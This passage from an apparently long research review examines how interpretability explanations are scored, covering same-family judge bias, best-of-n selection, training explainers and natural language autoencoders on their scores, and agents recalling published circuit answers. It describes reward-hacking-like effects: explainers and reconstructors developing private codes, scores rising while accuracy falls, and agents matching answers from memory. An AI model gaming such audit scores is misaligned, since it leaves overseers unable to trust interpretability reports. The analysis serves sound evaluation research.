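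Task success rates help distinguish these possibilities. The six Claude agents had an average rank among the 25 of 5.5 by success rate, 7.7 from Opus and 10.5 from GPT-5.5, so even the Claude judge ranked them lower than their success rates did. Both judges gave the top three places to OpenAI's three agents, which were third, seventh and ninth by success rate. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret the 0.75 as self-preference by Opus, but these rankings suggest that much of it may come from GPT-5.5's low marks for Claude agents. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges were also rating service and adherence to company policy.

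Bodhwani and colleagues found that the bonus had little effect on the overall ranking. The rankings by Opus and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.92, and Opus's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by success. The bonus could still decide whether an agent reaches a fixed pass mark. Close comparisons were unreliable for other reasons too. When two agents' success rates were less than 0.1 apart, Opus rated the less successful one higher 31% of the time (27 of 87 pairs). Averaging four judges, two from each developer, also gave 27 errors.

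Evidence from a deployed system is more mixed. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes an agent that drafts replies to technical support tickets at Amazon. A panel of three judges from other model families checked 1,121 factual claims in the agent's replies against human engineers' replies, and a fourth judge, from the agent's own family, checked the same claims separately. The panel called 245 claims correct and 57 incorrect. The same-family judge called 279 correct, 164 incorrect and the rest unverifiable. Of the claims each called either correct or incorrect, the panel rated 81% correct and the same-family judge 63%.

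The same-family judge also preferred the agent's replies over the engineers' less often than the panel did. So it didn't consistently favour the agent, though a crossed comparison would be stronger evidence. The difference in strictness may be partly because the panel needs two votes to call a claim incorrect, while a single judge needs only its own. Masoero also withholds the models' names, so readers can't tell whether the result agrees with the one for Claude and GPT.

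### Do these results apply to explanations of a model?

The judges in these experiments marked exam answers, compared replies or rated agents. None graded explanations of neurons, features or whole models, so the evidence on model families comes from other tasks. How well it applies to explanations depends on whether the grader is a judge or a simulator.

Judges of feature labels and audit reports resemble the judges in these experiments, because the score is the judge's own verdict. If an explainer and a judge both misread a passage about a hanged man as being about pictures on a wall, the judge will probably approve a label that repeats the mistake. The effect may differ in size, though, because Goel's judges had only their own knowledge, while a judge of feature labels usually sees the texts on which the feature fired, and these can correct a shared assumption.

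*GAUGE* offers some support for this. About 40% of all conversations ended in failure. The failure rate was 20% among conversations that a judge approved after reading the agent's actions and the customer's goal, and 33% among those that a judge rated as satisfying after reading only the conversation. The two judges also answered different questions, one about the quality of the service and the other about how it felt to the customer, so access to evidence may not explain the whole gap.

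A simulator gives no verdict that could be biased, because it only predicts activations, and a program checks those predictions against the real ones. In the calculation at the start of this section, a wrong explanation passes when the grader also makes a mistake. With a simulator, two such errors lead to a pass only if the resulting prediction happens to match the recorded activation, which the explainer can't influence.

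A simulator similar to the explainer can still score higher because it is more likely to interpret the wording as the explainer intended. For example, if the explainer wrote "mentions of pizza and related food items" and meant Italian food in general, a simulator from its own family may be more likely to read it that way. It would then predict the neuron's activations better than a simulator that took the phrase to mean pizza ingredients. The higher score would reflect correct information that the explanation conveyed to that simulator, but it would overstate how much other readers would learn from it. The private codes that Dingeto found between an explainer and its reconstructor are an extreme form of this effect.

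Two related models may also share expectations about what neurons usually respond to, so the simulator may guess correctly where the explanation is vague. Shuffling the explanations would show how much of a score comes from guesses that need no explanation, but not how much comes from filling in the gaps in a vague explanation.

To measure any of this directly, researchers would have to cross the two roles. Explainers *A* and *B*, from different developers, would each describe the same features, and simulators from both developers would grade all the descriptions on the same texts. If $S_{AB}$ is the average score of *A*'s explanations with *B*'s simulator, the same-family bonus is

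$$(S_{AA} - S_{AB}) - (S_{BA} - S_{BB})$$

This cancels out any general advantage of a better explainer or simulator. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a Qwen model and a Mistral model test each other's descriptions. This avoids self-grading but provides only $S_{AB}$ and $S_{BA}$, and calculating the bonus also requires the scores that each model would give its own descriptions.

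The related simulator may share the explainer's reading of a phrase or its guesses about the feature, and a positive result would not distinguish between the two. Researchers could separate them by making the vague phrases more precise, for example by replacing "related food items" with a list of the foods the explainer meant. If the bonus came from a shared reading, it should shrink, because the other developer's simulator would now interpret the explanation correctly as well.

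## What happens when explanations are chosen or trained for their scores?

A researcher who only reads a score can allow for its errors. This is harder when the researcher also uses the score to choose explanations or train the explainer, because the errors then affect which explanations are kept or written. A flaw that is rare among explanations in general can become common among those with the highest scores.

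### Picking the best of ten

Suppose an explainer writes ten equally good explanations of a feature, and each score contains a random error. The explanation with the highest score is the one with the most favorable error, so its score will overstate its quality.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that any one of them is below *t* standard deviations is $\Phi(t)$, the cumulative normal distribution. The largest of *n* independent errors is below *t* only if all of them are, so

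$$P(\text{largest error} < t) = \Phi(t)^n$$

With ten explanations, this probability reaches one half at *t* = 1.50, because Φ(1.50) is about 0.933 and 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. The average of the largest error is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, because the largest error is occasionally much larger than usual. The winning explanation's score is therefore about 0.15 too high on average. The figure would be 0.06 with two explanations and 0.22 with 50.

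Choosing by score still helps if the explanations differ in true quality. If that quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of ten explanations will score 0.22 above the average and will actually be 0.11 better.

Sometimes the scores of different explanations differ by much more than luck would produce. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) show five descriptions that a model wrote of one neuron. Four scored between 0.01 and 0.28, and the fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. To check how much luck had inflated the winning scores, they chose the best of 25 descriptions for each of 100 neurons on one set of texts, then scored it again on another. The two scores differed by only 0.04 on average, and the second was often slightly lower.

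Scoring the highest-scoring explanation again on new texts corrects for luck, but a flaw that raised its score once will usually raise it again. Suppose that 5% of explanations have a flaw that makes the grader score them above any sound one. A researcher who grades one explanation per feature will get a flawed one 5% of the time. If the researcher instead keeps the best of ten, the result will be flawed whenever at least one of the ten is, which happens 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time. With 50 candidates, it happens 92% of the time, even though the grader is as accurate as before on any single explanation.

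### How much of a score is luck?

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) measures how much scores change when a researcher makes a different but equally reasonable choice. They studied features from Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, both language models. They drew a new sample of example texts, took texts from another source, switched the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, or paraphrased the explanations.

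Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in typical scores from one feature to another and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score from one run to the next. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score. A value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is almost no guide to its score in the next, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything under 0.5 poor.

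The table gives their results for Pythia-160M. Purity is a score for whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit the explanation.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Source of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

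For simulation and detection, changing the explainer affected the results less than redrawing the texts did. On Pythia-160M, the draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. A paper that compares two designs on a single draw could therefore easily report a difference that comes from the texts.

The intraclass correlation also estimates how much of a feature's lead over the average would remain on another draw. For a feature that scored 0.20 above average, the expected lead on the next draw was only about 0.04 on detection and zero on simulation. Consistent with this, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as often as expected by chance for simulation, detection and purity. Averages over many features were steadier, with the mean detection score staying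 between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text.

These results matter most to researchers who select individual features to study or who compare autoencoders. They apply less directly to choosing among ten explanations of the same feature. Researchers usually score all ten on the same texts, so an easy sample raises all the scores and may not change which explanation scores highest. A low intraclass correlation also doesn't mean that the random error is large in absolute terms, since the correlation can be low when the features are all about equally easy to explain.

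Gemini Flash did all the grading, so the study can't show how much the scores would change with another grader. It also doesn't test whether the scores are accurate, since a grader that repeated the same mistakes would still give stable scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends that researchers repeat their evaluation on several draws and report how stable the scores are.

The low figure for paraphrased explanations under fuzzing is a particular concern for training. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing scores depend more on wording than on meaning. If so, an explainer trained on those scores could raise them just by rephrasing its explanations. However, random error could also produce the low figure, and only grading each wording several times would show which cause is responsible.

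### Training an explainer on the winners

Training goes further than selection because the explainer learns to write more explanations like the winners. In the example above, 40% of the winners had the flaw. If the explainer learns to reproduce the flaw at that rate, there is a 99% chance that at least one of its next ten explanations will have it. The flaw could be anything that raises scores without making explanations truer, such as exploiting accidental cues in the test items. People can also deliberately mislead graders to get a false explanation accepted.

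In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained GPT-4o-mini to explain neurons, using its own highest-scoring descriptions. The model first wrote 50 descriptions for each of about 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and a simulator scored them. The untrained model would have needed about 150 descriptions per neuron to match the trained model's best of 50.

The team trained a smaller model as the simulator for speed. The first version learned from randomly chosen descriptions, and the second learned from the descriptions that the first scored highest. The explainer and the final simulator had therefore both learned from descriptions that a simulator had selected.

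To see whether this had made the scores misleading, Choi and colleagues compared the trained explainer with a human expert on 100 neurons. Both could test descriptions on the simulator, but the expert averaged three attempts per neuron, while the explainer had 25. On new texts, the explainer's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. When the simulator was Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained on such descriptions, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The explainer's lead was smaller in absolute terms with Llama, but it was about 11% or 12% of the expert's score in both cases. This is fairly good evidence that the explainer had not just learned to suit one simulator.

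The simulators' scores are weaker evidence that the descriptions were right. Each test set consisted of the 20 texts with the strongest activations and five random ones, so neither simulator's scores would have shown that a description was too broad. Choi and colleagues report that people using the descriptions needed them to be more precise, and that some "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also warn that a trained simulator may learn patterns that people can't interpret, and so give high scores to descriptions that people find less clear.

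One response is to train the explainer on the subject model's activations, without a simulator. In *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an explainer wrote several explanations of each feature. A second language model wrote texts to fit each explanation, and the researchers ran those texts through the subject model. An explanation's score was the strongest activation that any of its texts produced. The researchers then trained the explainer on pairs of explanations to prefer the higher-scoring one. They ran the whole process twice.

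The gains were largest on measures close to this target. After the first round in Llama 3.1 8B, texts written from an explanation activated the feature 26% more often. A score for how well explanations identify activating texts rose by about 20 points, while a score for how well they describe the feature's effect on the model's output rose by only 5. This last gain is the hardest to dismiss because the training did not reward it.

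One feature shows what the target leaves out. The trained explainer connected it with the Dart programming language and listed terms including "dart:core", "Zone", "async" and "Future". A text written from that explanation used all of these in one sentence and produced an activation of 135.54, higher than the maximum of 80.589 that Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature. A text written from Neuronpedia's broader explanation, about web development and programming, produced no activation.

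He and colleagues treat the new maximum as confirmation that their method works. It does show that at least some of the listed terms activate the feature. But a sentence full of triggers is unlike the text in which the feature normally fires, and a description that produces the strongest possible response may not best describe the feature's ordinary behaviour. The training score counts only the strongest activation, so an explanation isn't penalized if its other texts fail to activate the feature or if it omits a weaker trigger. Using real activations stops the explainer from exploiting a simulator's quirks, but it doesn't ensure that the highest-scoring explanation is the most accurate.

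Similar methods can train a model to explain its own behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores such explanations by how well an outside simulator or judge can use them to predict what the model does. In one example, a model says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement is true, an auditor can use it to predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little. When the same model produces both the explanation and the behaviour, training might also raise the score by simplifying the behaviour, which would make the explanation more accurate but might make the model worse.

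### When the grader is in training too

In a natural language autoencoder, the explainer trains together with its grader, the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward the explainer when the reconstructor's rebuilt activation is close to the original, and they train the reconstructor on the explainer's current explanations.

A little mathematics shows why such a pair could settle on misleading words. For a description *z*, the reconstruction with the smallest average squared error is

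$$\hat{h}(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$$

which is the average of all the activations for which the explainer writes *z*. The formula depends on when the explainer uses the words, not on what they mean in English. If the explainer swapped "recipe" and "contract" in every description, an ideal reconstructor could learn the swap and reach exactly the same score.

Such a code could develop gradually. Suppose the explainer happens to mention autumn slightly more often when it describes activations from recipes. The reconstructor learns to treat "autumn" as a sign of a recipe. Mentioning autumn now improves the score on recipes, so the explainer learns to do it more often, which makes the sign more reliable. A person who reads the description will wrongly conclude that the activations represent a season.

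Real pairs have some protection against this. Both models start as copies of the subject model, in which "recipe" already has its usual associations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also teach both models from summaries written by Claude before the main training, then penalize the explainer during the main training for straying far from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce hidden codes even with these protections, though they have not seen this happen.

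Their tests with paraphrased, shuffled and translated descriptions are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, especially because the small loss in score did not grow during training. The tests would not rule out the autumn code, because "automne" carries the same signal in French.

Two other alterations lowered the scores substantially, and the drop may have grown later in training. One removed claims that contradicted each other, and the other condensed the descriptions to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both remove information, so lower scores are unsurprising and not clear evidence of a code. This is fair, but at least one claim in a contradictory pair must be false. If the reconstructor relies on such claims, the score rewards the explainer for keeping them.

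The researchers tested this more directly by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims about the source text raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, which suggests that training should favour true claims. But the effect was noisy, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Šekrst and Geld note that deleting a false claim related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false one. They argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording brings it to the right activation, and that true claims do well because their wording usually brings it closest.

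One experiment supports the view that training selects for usefulness. For *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the MATS team added a sentence to each of Claude's initial descriptions saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The explainer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within 100 steps of the main training. When the team instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. A sentence that appears in every description doesn't help the reconstructor identify the activation it is rebuilding, and it takes up space.

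False claims that vary with the text were much more persistent. The team's pair that started from deliberately false descriptions explained only 0.33 of the variance before the main training. By the end, it explained almost as much as the ordinary pair, although under 1% of its claims were plausible even then. In the ordinary pair, the variance explained rose from 0.61 to 0.70 while the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. These figures come from a small, older model and may not apply to larger ones, especially as Anthropic's own pairs did not show such a fall. But they show that a reconstruction score can rise while accuracy falls sharply.

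A pair can also raise its score with words that are true but uninformative. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version in which the explainer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description explained 0.64 of the variance, while the full pair explained about 0.8. Copying could therefore produce most of the score without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. This version did about as well as the alternatives on their other tests, so Bazzani and Mossing do not currently consider the copying a major problem.

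### Adding a reward for accuracy

Researchers have reason to try rewarding truth separately, because reconstruction may not favour it strongly enough. With longer training in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the reconstruction score improved but some abilities declined, including revealing how the subject model had solved a mathematics problem and when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest, as one explanation, that details useful to an auditor were replaced by details more useful to the reconstructor.

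The first approach was to penalise false claims throughout training. This reduced false claims, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer. One source text was about a Korean language programme that gave out Cornell gift cards. The ordinary explainer wrongly placed the programme at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the explainer trained for accuracy described a "likely university setting". The second description is more accurate, but it would help an auditor less if the university's name mattered.

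Rewarding accuracy for a shorter period worked better. Bazzani and Mossing trained the pair on reconstruction as usual and added the accuracy reward only for the final 50 steps. Claims about the source text became substantially more accurate, and a rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but the other tests showed no meaningful decline.

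Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reward for accuracy and also measured the improvement. This circularity is a wider problem for auditing tools that researchers develop using model-judged measures. It is mild here because Opus could check each claim against the source text, so its grades did not rest on opinion alone. Still, if Opus consistently misread some kind of claim, the explainer would learn to make that mistake and Opus would score it as an improvement. Having people or an unrelated model grade a sample would test for this.

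The reward also covers only what Opus can check. Opus was told to compare claims with the text and several possible continuations, and to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. Training could therefore make an explainer more accurate about the text while leaving its claims about the model's hidden aims, which matter most in an audit, just as unreliable.

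## Can an interpretability agent pass because it already knows the expected answer?

An interpretability agent chooses what to test, whereas an explainer given a fixed set of texts can only summarise them. The agent forms a hypothesis about part of a subject model, runs an experiment, and uses the result to revise the hypothesis or try another. It then writes a report in its own words, and researchers usually have a judge compare that report with an explanation that people wrote earlier. Because the judge is comparing two texts, an agent can produce a matching report without learning anything from its experiments, for instance if the published explanation was in its training data.

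### The first agents

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early test for interpretability agents, made up of more than 2,000 small functions with known rules. One function might return a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". The agent could try any input. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

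Prior knowledge can mislead an agent. If "Japan" returns "Tokyo", the agent can guess the rule at once and stop before it tries "Peru", which is an exception. Agents tended to miss small exceptions like this. They also searched too narrowly. On functions that respond to words about one topic, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it chose its own test words, but 0.89 when it read the results for a ready-made list. Agents often began with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids.

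The scoring of written descriptions was lenient. A language model read each description and picked which of three examples came from the function described. GPT-4's descriptions of functions that rearrange text scored 0.82 on this test, but the code it wrote for those functions exactly reproduced their behaviour only 23% of the time.

The same group then built MAIA, the agent that experiments on image models. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) tested MAIA's labels by having language models use them to predict which new images would activate a neuron, then measuring the activations. They also made 85 artificial neurons with known triggers and asked people which of two labels was closer to the truth. People preferred MAIA's labels to those of a one-step method in 73% of comparisons, and to those of human experts in 53%.

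Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs supervision, partly because it is prone to confirmation bias. As a safeguard, MAIA can send an image to a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which describes it without access to the earlier experiments. This removes expectations formed during the investigation, but not those that both copies acquired in training.

### Six published circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together carry out a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small and handles indirect object identification (IOI). When the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit leads the model to predict "Mary". Some of its heads, the "name movers", copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Others stop the name movers from copying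 "John".

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce six published circuit analyses. Each circuit had 8 to 64 components, which the original researchers had sorted into two to seven groups by function. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could see which tokens a head attended to, translate the head's output into likely next words, and replace that output with the head's output on a different prompt. On average it made 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds.

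Claude then grouped the components based on its descriptions. As the judge, GPT-5 chose the published group description that best fit each of Claude's descriptions.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a ready-made set of experimental results and had it answer in one step. This baseline did about as well as the agent. Both came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently.

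The agent's own experiments may have added little, or the test may have missed what they added. When the agent studied head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover, it tried sentences about companies as well as people and reported that the head works only for human names. The published description doesn't mention companies, and the judge only picks one of six descriptions, so this finding could not have raised the agent's score even if it was correct.

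Parts of the test are also easy to pass. In the Greater-Than circuit, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The judge has only two published descriptions to choose from, one covering all four of the circuit's feed-forward layers and the other covering all eight of its attention heads. A judge could therefore choose correctly from any description that revealed the component's type, even if it got the function wrong.

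### What the models remembered

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it experiments or web access. Claude named the original paper and listed heads by number. The answer they print puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups, with two wrong entries. GPT-5 recalled less, and its printed answer puts six of the 18 in the right groups.

The agent and the judge came from different developers, but both had learned about this circuit because the analysis is famous. A judge from a third developer would probably know it too. The agent can benefit from its memory even if the judge has none, because the judge is given the published descriptions and any competent judge will match them with the agent's paraphrase. The agent's printed summary for head 9.9 begins with the layer and head numbers, and a judge that saw them might recognise the head from memory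 and ignore the description.

The agent's work did not reveal that it remembered the published findings. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and it mostly used its own terms, although one of the baseline's descriptions called head 9.9 a "name mover". It also made mistakes despite knowing the findings, so an imperfect score does not show that an agent worked out the answer for itself.

Guessing is harder to rule out than memory. The Entity Tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B names the object in a given box after a prompt has listed what each box contains. Claude said every time that it did not know this circuit, but it still suggested that some heads would link each object to its box, others would find the box in question, and later heads would retrieve the object. The original researchers had found broadly the same thing. Claude was wrong about where the retrieval happens, suggesting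 layers 8 to 11 when the published heads are in layers 14 to 29. But the test would not have exposed that error, because the researchers running it tell the agent which heads to study. The agent can get much of the explanation right by working out how a model would be likely to solve the task, just as a simulator can predict a classifier's answers from the task alone.

### Scrambling the evidence

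To find out whether Claude's answers about the IOI circuit depended on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 only the shuffled version remains. If Claude were only reciting the published roles, corrupting the results should hardly affect its accuracy. The researchers tested seven levels of α three times each. For both the agent and the one-step baseline, accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply.

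The fall in scores shows that memory alone did not produce them. The flat stretch below α = 0.7 is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may still have been able to read the results. On one prompt, head 9.9 puts 0.87 of its attention on the correct name, "Ryan". At α = 0.7, that peak shrinks to about 0.26, and a false peak of about 0.61 appears on a random token. This would mislead anyone who saw only one prompt, but if each prompt is shuffled separately, the pattern is still visible across ten prompts, because the false peaks land in different places while the real one always falls on the recipient's name. At α = 0.9, the real peak is only 0.09.

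The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that Claude worked without relying on memory when the results were intact. Claude was instructed to base its conclusions only on the experiments, so it may have described the corrupted results even though it knew the published answer. When the results were intact, its memory and the evidence supported the same answer, and the test cannot separate their effects. Researchers could learn more by corrupting the results for an unpublished circuit in the same way. If accuracy there began to fall at a lower α, memory was probably helping with the IOI circuit.

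### When the published answer is doubtful

Even when an agent matches a published explanation without relying on memory, the match shows that the agent is right only if the published explanation is right. An earlier analysis of the IOI circuit in another model, Pythia-160M, labels head 2.6 a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head might fit its label better on IOI sentences. But if the label is wrong, an agent scores higher by repeating it from memory than by reporting what its experiments showed.

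The Entity Tracking circuit has a similar problem. Its original analysis labels 40 heads "value fetchers", which should attend to the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples and reported that only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. The rate for individual heads ranged from 2% to 90%. The label may still be a fair summary of the group, but the judge uses it to grade the agent's description of each head separately.

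### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a judge nor a published answer. If two attention heads perform the same function, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

An attention head has two sets of weights. One, the KQ circuit, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the other, the OV circuit, determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately for every pair of heads and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved on 40 examples. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

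$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the swap leaves the predictions unchanged and grows as they move apart.

These distances can then show whether a proposed grouping puts similar heads together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance from the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

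$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.67. A negative score means the head behaves more like the members of another group. The table gives average scores for five circuits. It omits Greater-Than because the test covers only attention heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-step baseline's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
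| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but their average scores were usually well below those of the published groups. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On the Pythia circuit, the correlation was only 0.03.

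This measurement doesn't use a language model's judgment. An agent could still recall the published IOI groups and score 0.21 with them, but it would get that score because the heads in those groups do behave alike. If the published grouping had been wrong, repeating it would have scored badly.

The test doesn't assess wording, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them "punctuation heads" would score no lower. The distances may also be misleading. Swapping two heads that do the same job could disrupt both if they encode information differently, while two heads that barely affect the output will look alike whatever they do. Even the published groups for Coloured Objects score only 0.02, which could mean that either the groups or the measure is poor.

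Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, since results vary a good deal between runs. On the Acronyms circuit, the best run reached 0.30, almost twice the score of the published groups. But that circuit has only eight heads, and picking the highest of many scores favours runs that did well by chance. They call the method a proof of concept.

### Circuits with no published answer

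Another way to prevent recall is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small models from an existing benchmark. Its creators had turned short programs into networks, then retrained them so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its function, so the original program serves as an answer key. Khan and colleagues left out the benchmark's two IOI models because agents might remember that circuit.

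One of these models outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. An agent correctly reported that the head computes a running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the "x" tokens. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far. The description was right about the output but wrong about the mechanism, so it received half credit.

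The researchers ran their agent with four different language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the results against the answer key, and only the lower grade counted. The agent did best with Gemini, scoring 0.59 out of 1 for describing components and identifying the overall task in 83% of cases.

To check the judges, two people rated a sample of the same outputs. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

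$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For ratings on a three-point scale, they used a version that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

| Subject of the rating | Between two people | Between people and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a component | 0.80 | 0.75 |
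| Description of the overall task | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Soundness of the plan for testing a hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.48 |

With an answer key, the model judges agreed with people about the descriptions nearly as well as people agreed with each other. The last row, which covers whether an agent's planned experiment would test its hypothesis, is less encouraging. For example, one agent planned to test its account of the running-fraction head by disabling the head. That would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to every token or mainly to the "x" tokens. The two people often disagreed about such plans, so their ratings are an unreliable standard for evaluating any judge. On a smaller sample that covered all four models, their agreement was only 0.37. Khan and colleagues therefore left this rating out of the benchmark's official scores.

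Agents can often guess the overall task without a sound experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. It intervened on the model to test what a component does in only 15 of them. In 12 it only observed the model, and in the other four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Yet it identified the overall task as often as the purpose-built agent did, about 77% of the time. Its descriptions of individual components were worse, so accurate component descriptions are better evidence that an agent has examined the model's internals.

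The researchers' own agent did better when it tested its hypotheses, but it kept most of its score without testing them. Removing the validation stage lowered its success at identifying the task from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4.

The published scores also allow a crossed check for a same-family bonus. For identifying the overall task, the GPT-5.4 agent received 0.73 from the GPT judge and 0.67 from the Gemini judge, while the Gemini agent received 0.85 and 0.90. The bonus is (0.73 − 0.67) − (0.85 − 0.90) = 0.11. For descriptions of components, the same calculation gives (0.48 − 0.58) − (0.60 − 0.67) = −0.03. Khan and colleagues likewise found that judges did not consistently favor their own family.

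Success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones. The researchers also tried the agent on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses, or appears to use, when it adds three numbers. The paper that identified this circuit had not given a role for each component, so the researchers worked out the roles with their own experiments. Three people rated the agent's descriptions. Claude got eight right, GPT-5.4 got six, and Gemini, which had done best on the artificial circuits, got only one. Although ten components from one circuit are a small sample, this is a large reversal. Gemini often credited a component with helping to produce the answer because the component's output resembled the answer.

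### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A model that reads activations directly can also fall back on what it already knows. Li and colleagues found that a model given only the text could answer questions about a subject model's activations as well as the activation-reading methods could. To separate the two models' knowledge, they then trained subject models on facts about invented people, such as their home countries and favourite foods. The model describing the activations had never seen these facts.

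In one version, each person's facts matched the associations of their name, and the better of two methods named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. The describers' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones the subject model had learned. In a third version, both the names and the facts were made up, and both methods scored zero on every question, although the subject model had learned the answers.

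Suppose a subject model has learned that an invented man called Hiroshi comes from Norway. A describer that answers "Japan" is wrong about the subject model. A judge without an answer key would probably accept the description because it also associates the name with Japan. Models from different developers could easily share this blind spot.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, teaching the made-up facts to the describer but not to the subject model. A describer that only reported the subject model's knowledge should have scored zero. Instead, the two methods averaged 0.37 and 0.27 across six kinds of fact. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 0.35 and 0.24, so the subject model's knowledge made no visible difference. Some right answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers and one method could make many attempts,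 but luck would have helped about equally in both arrangements.

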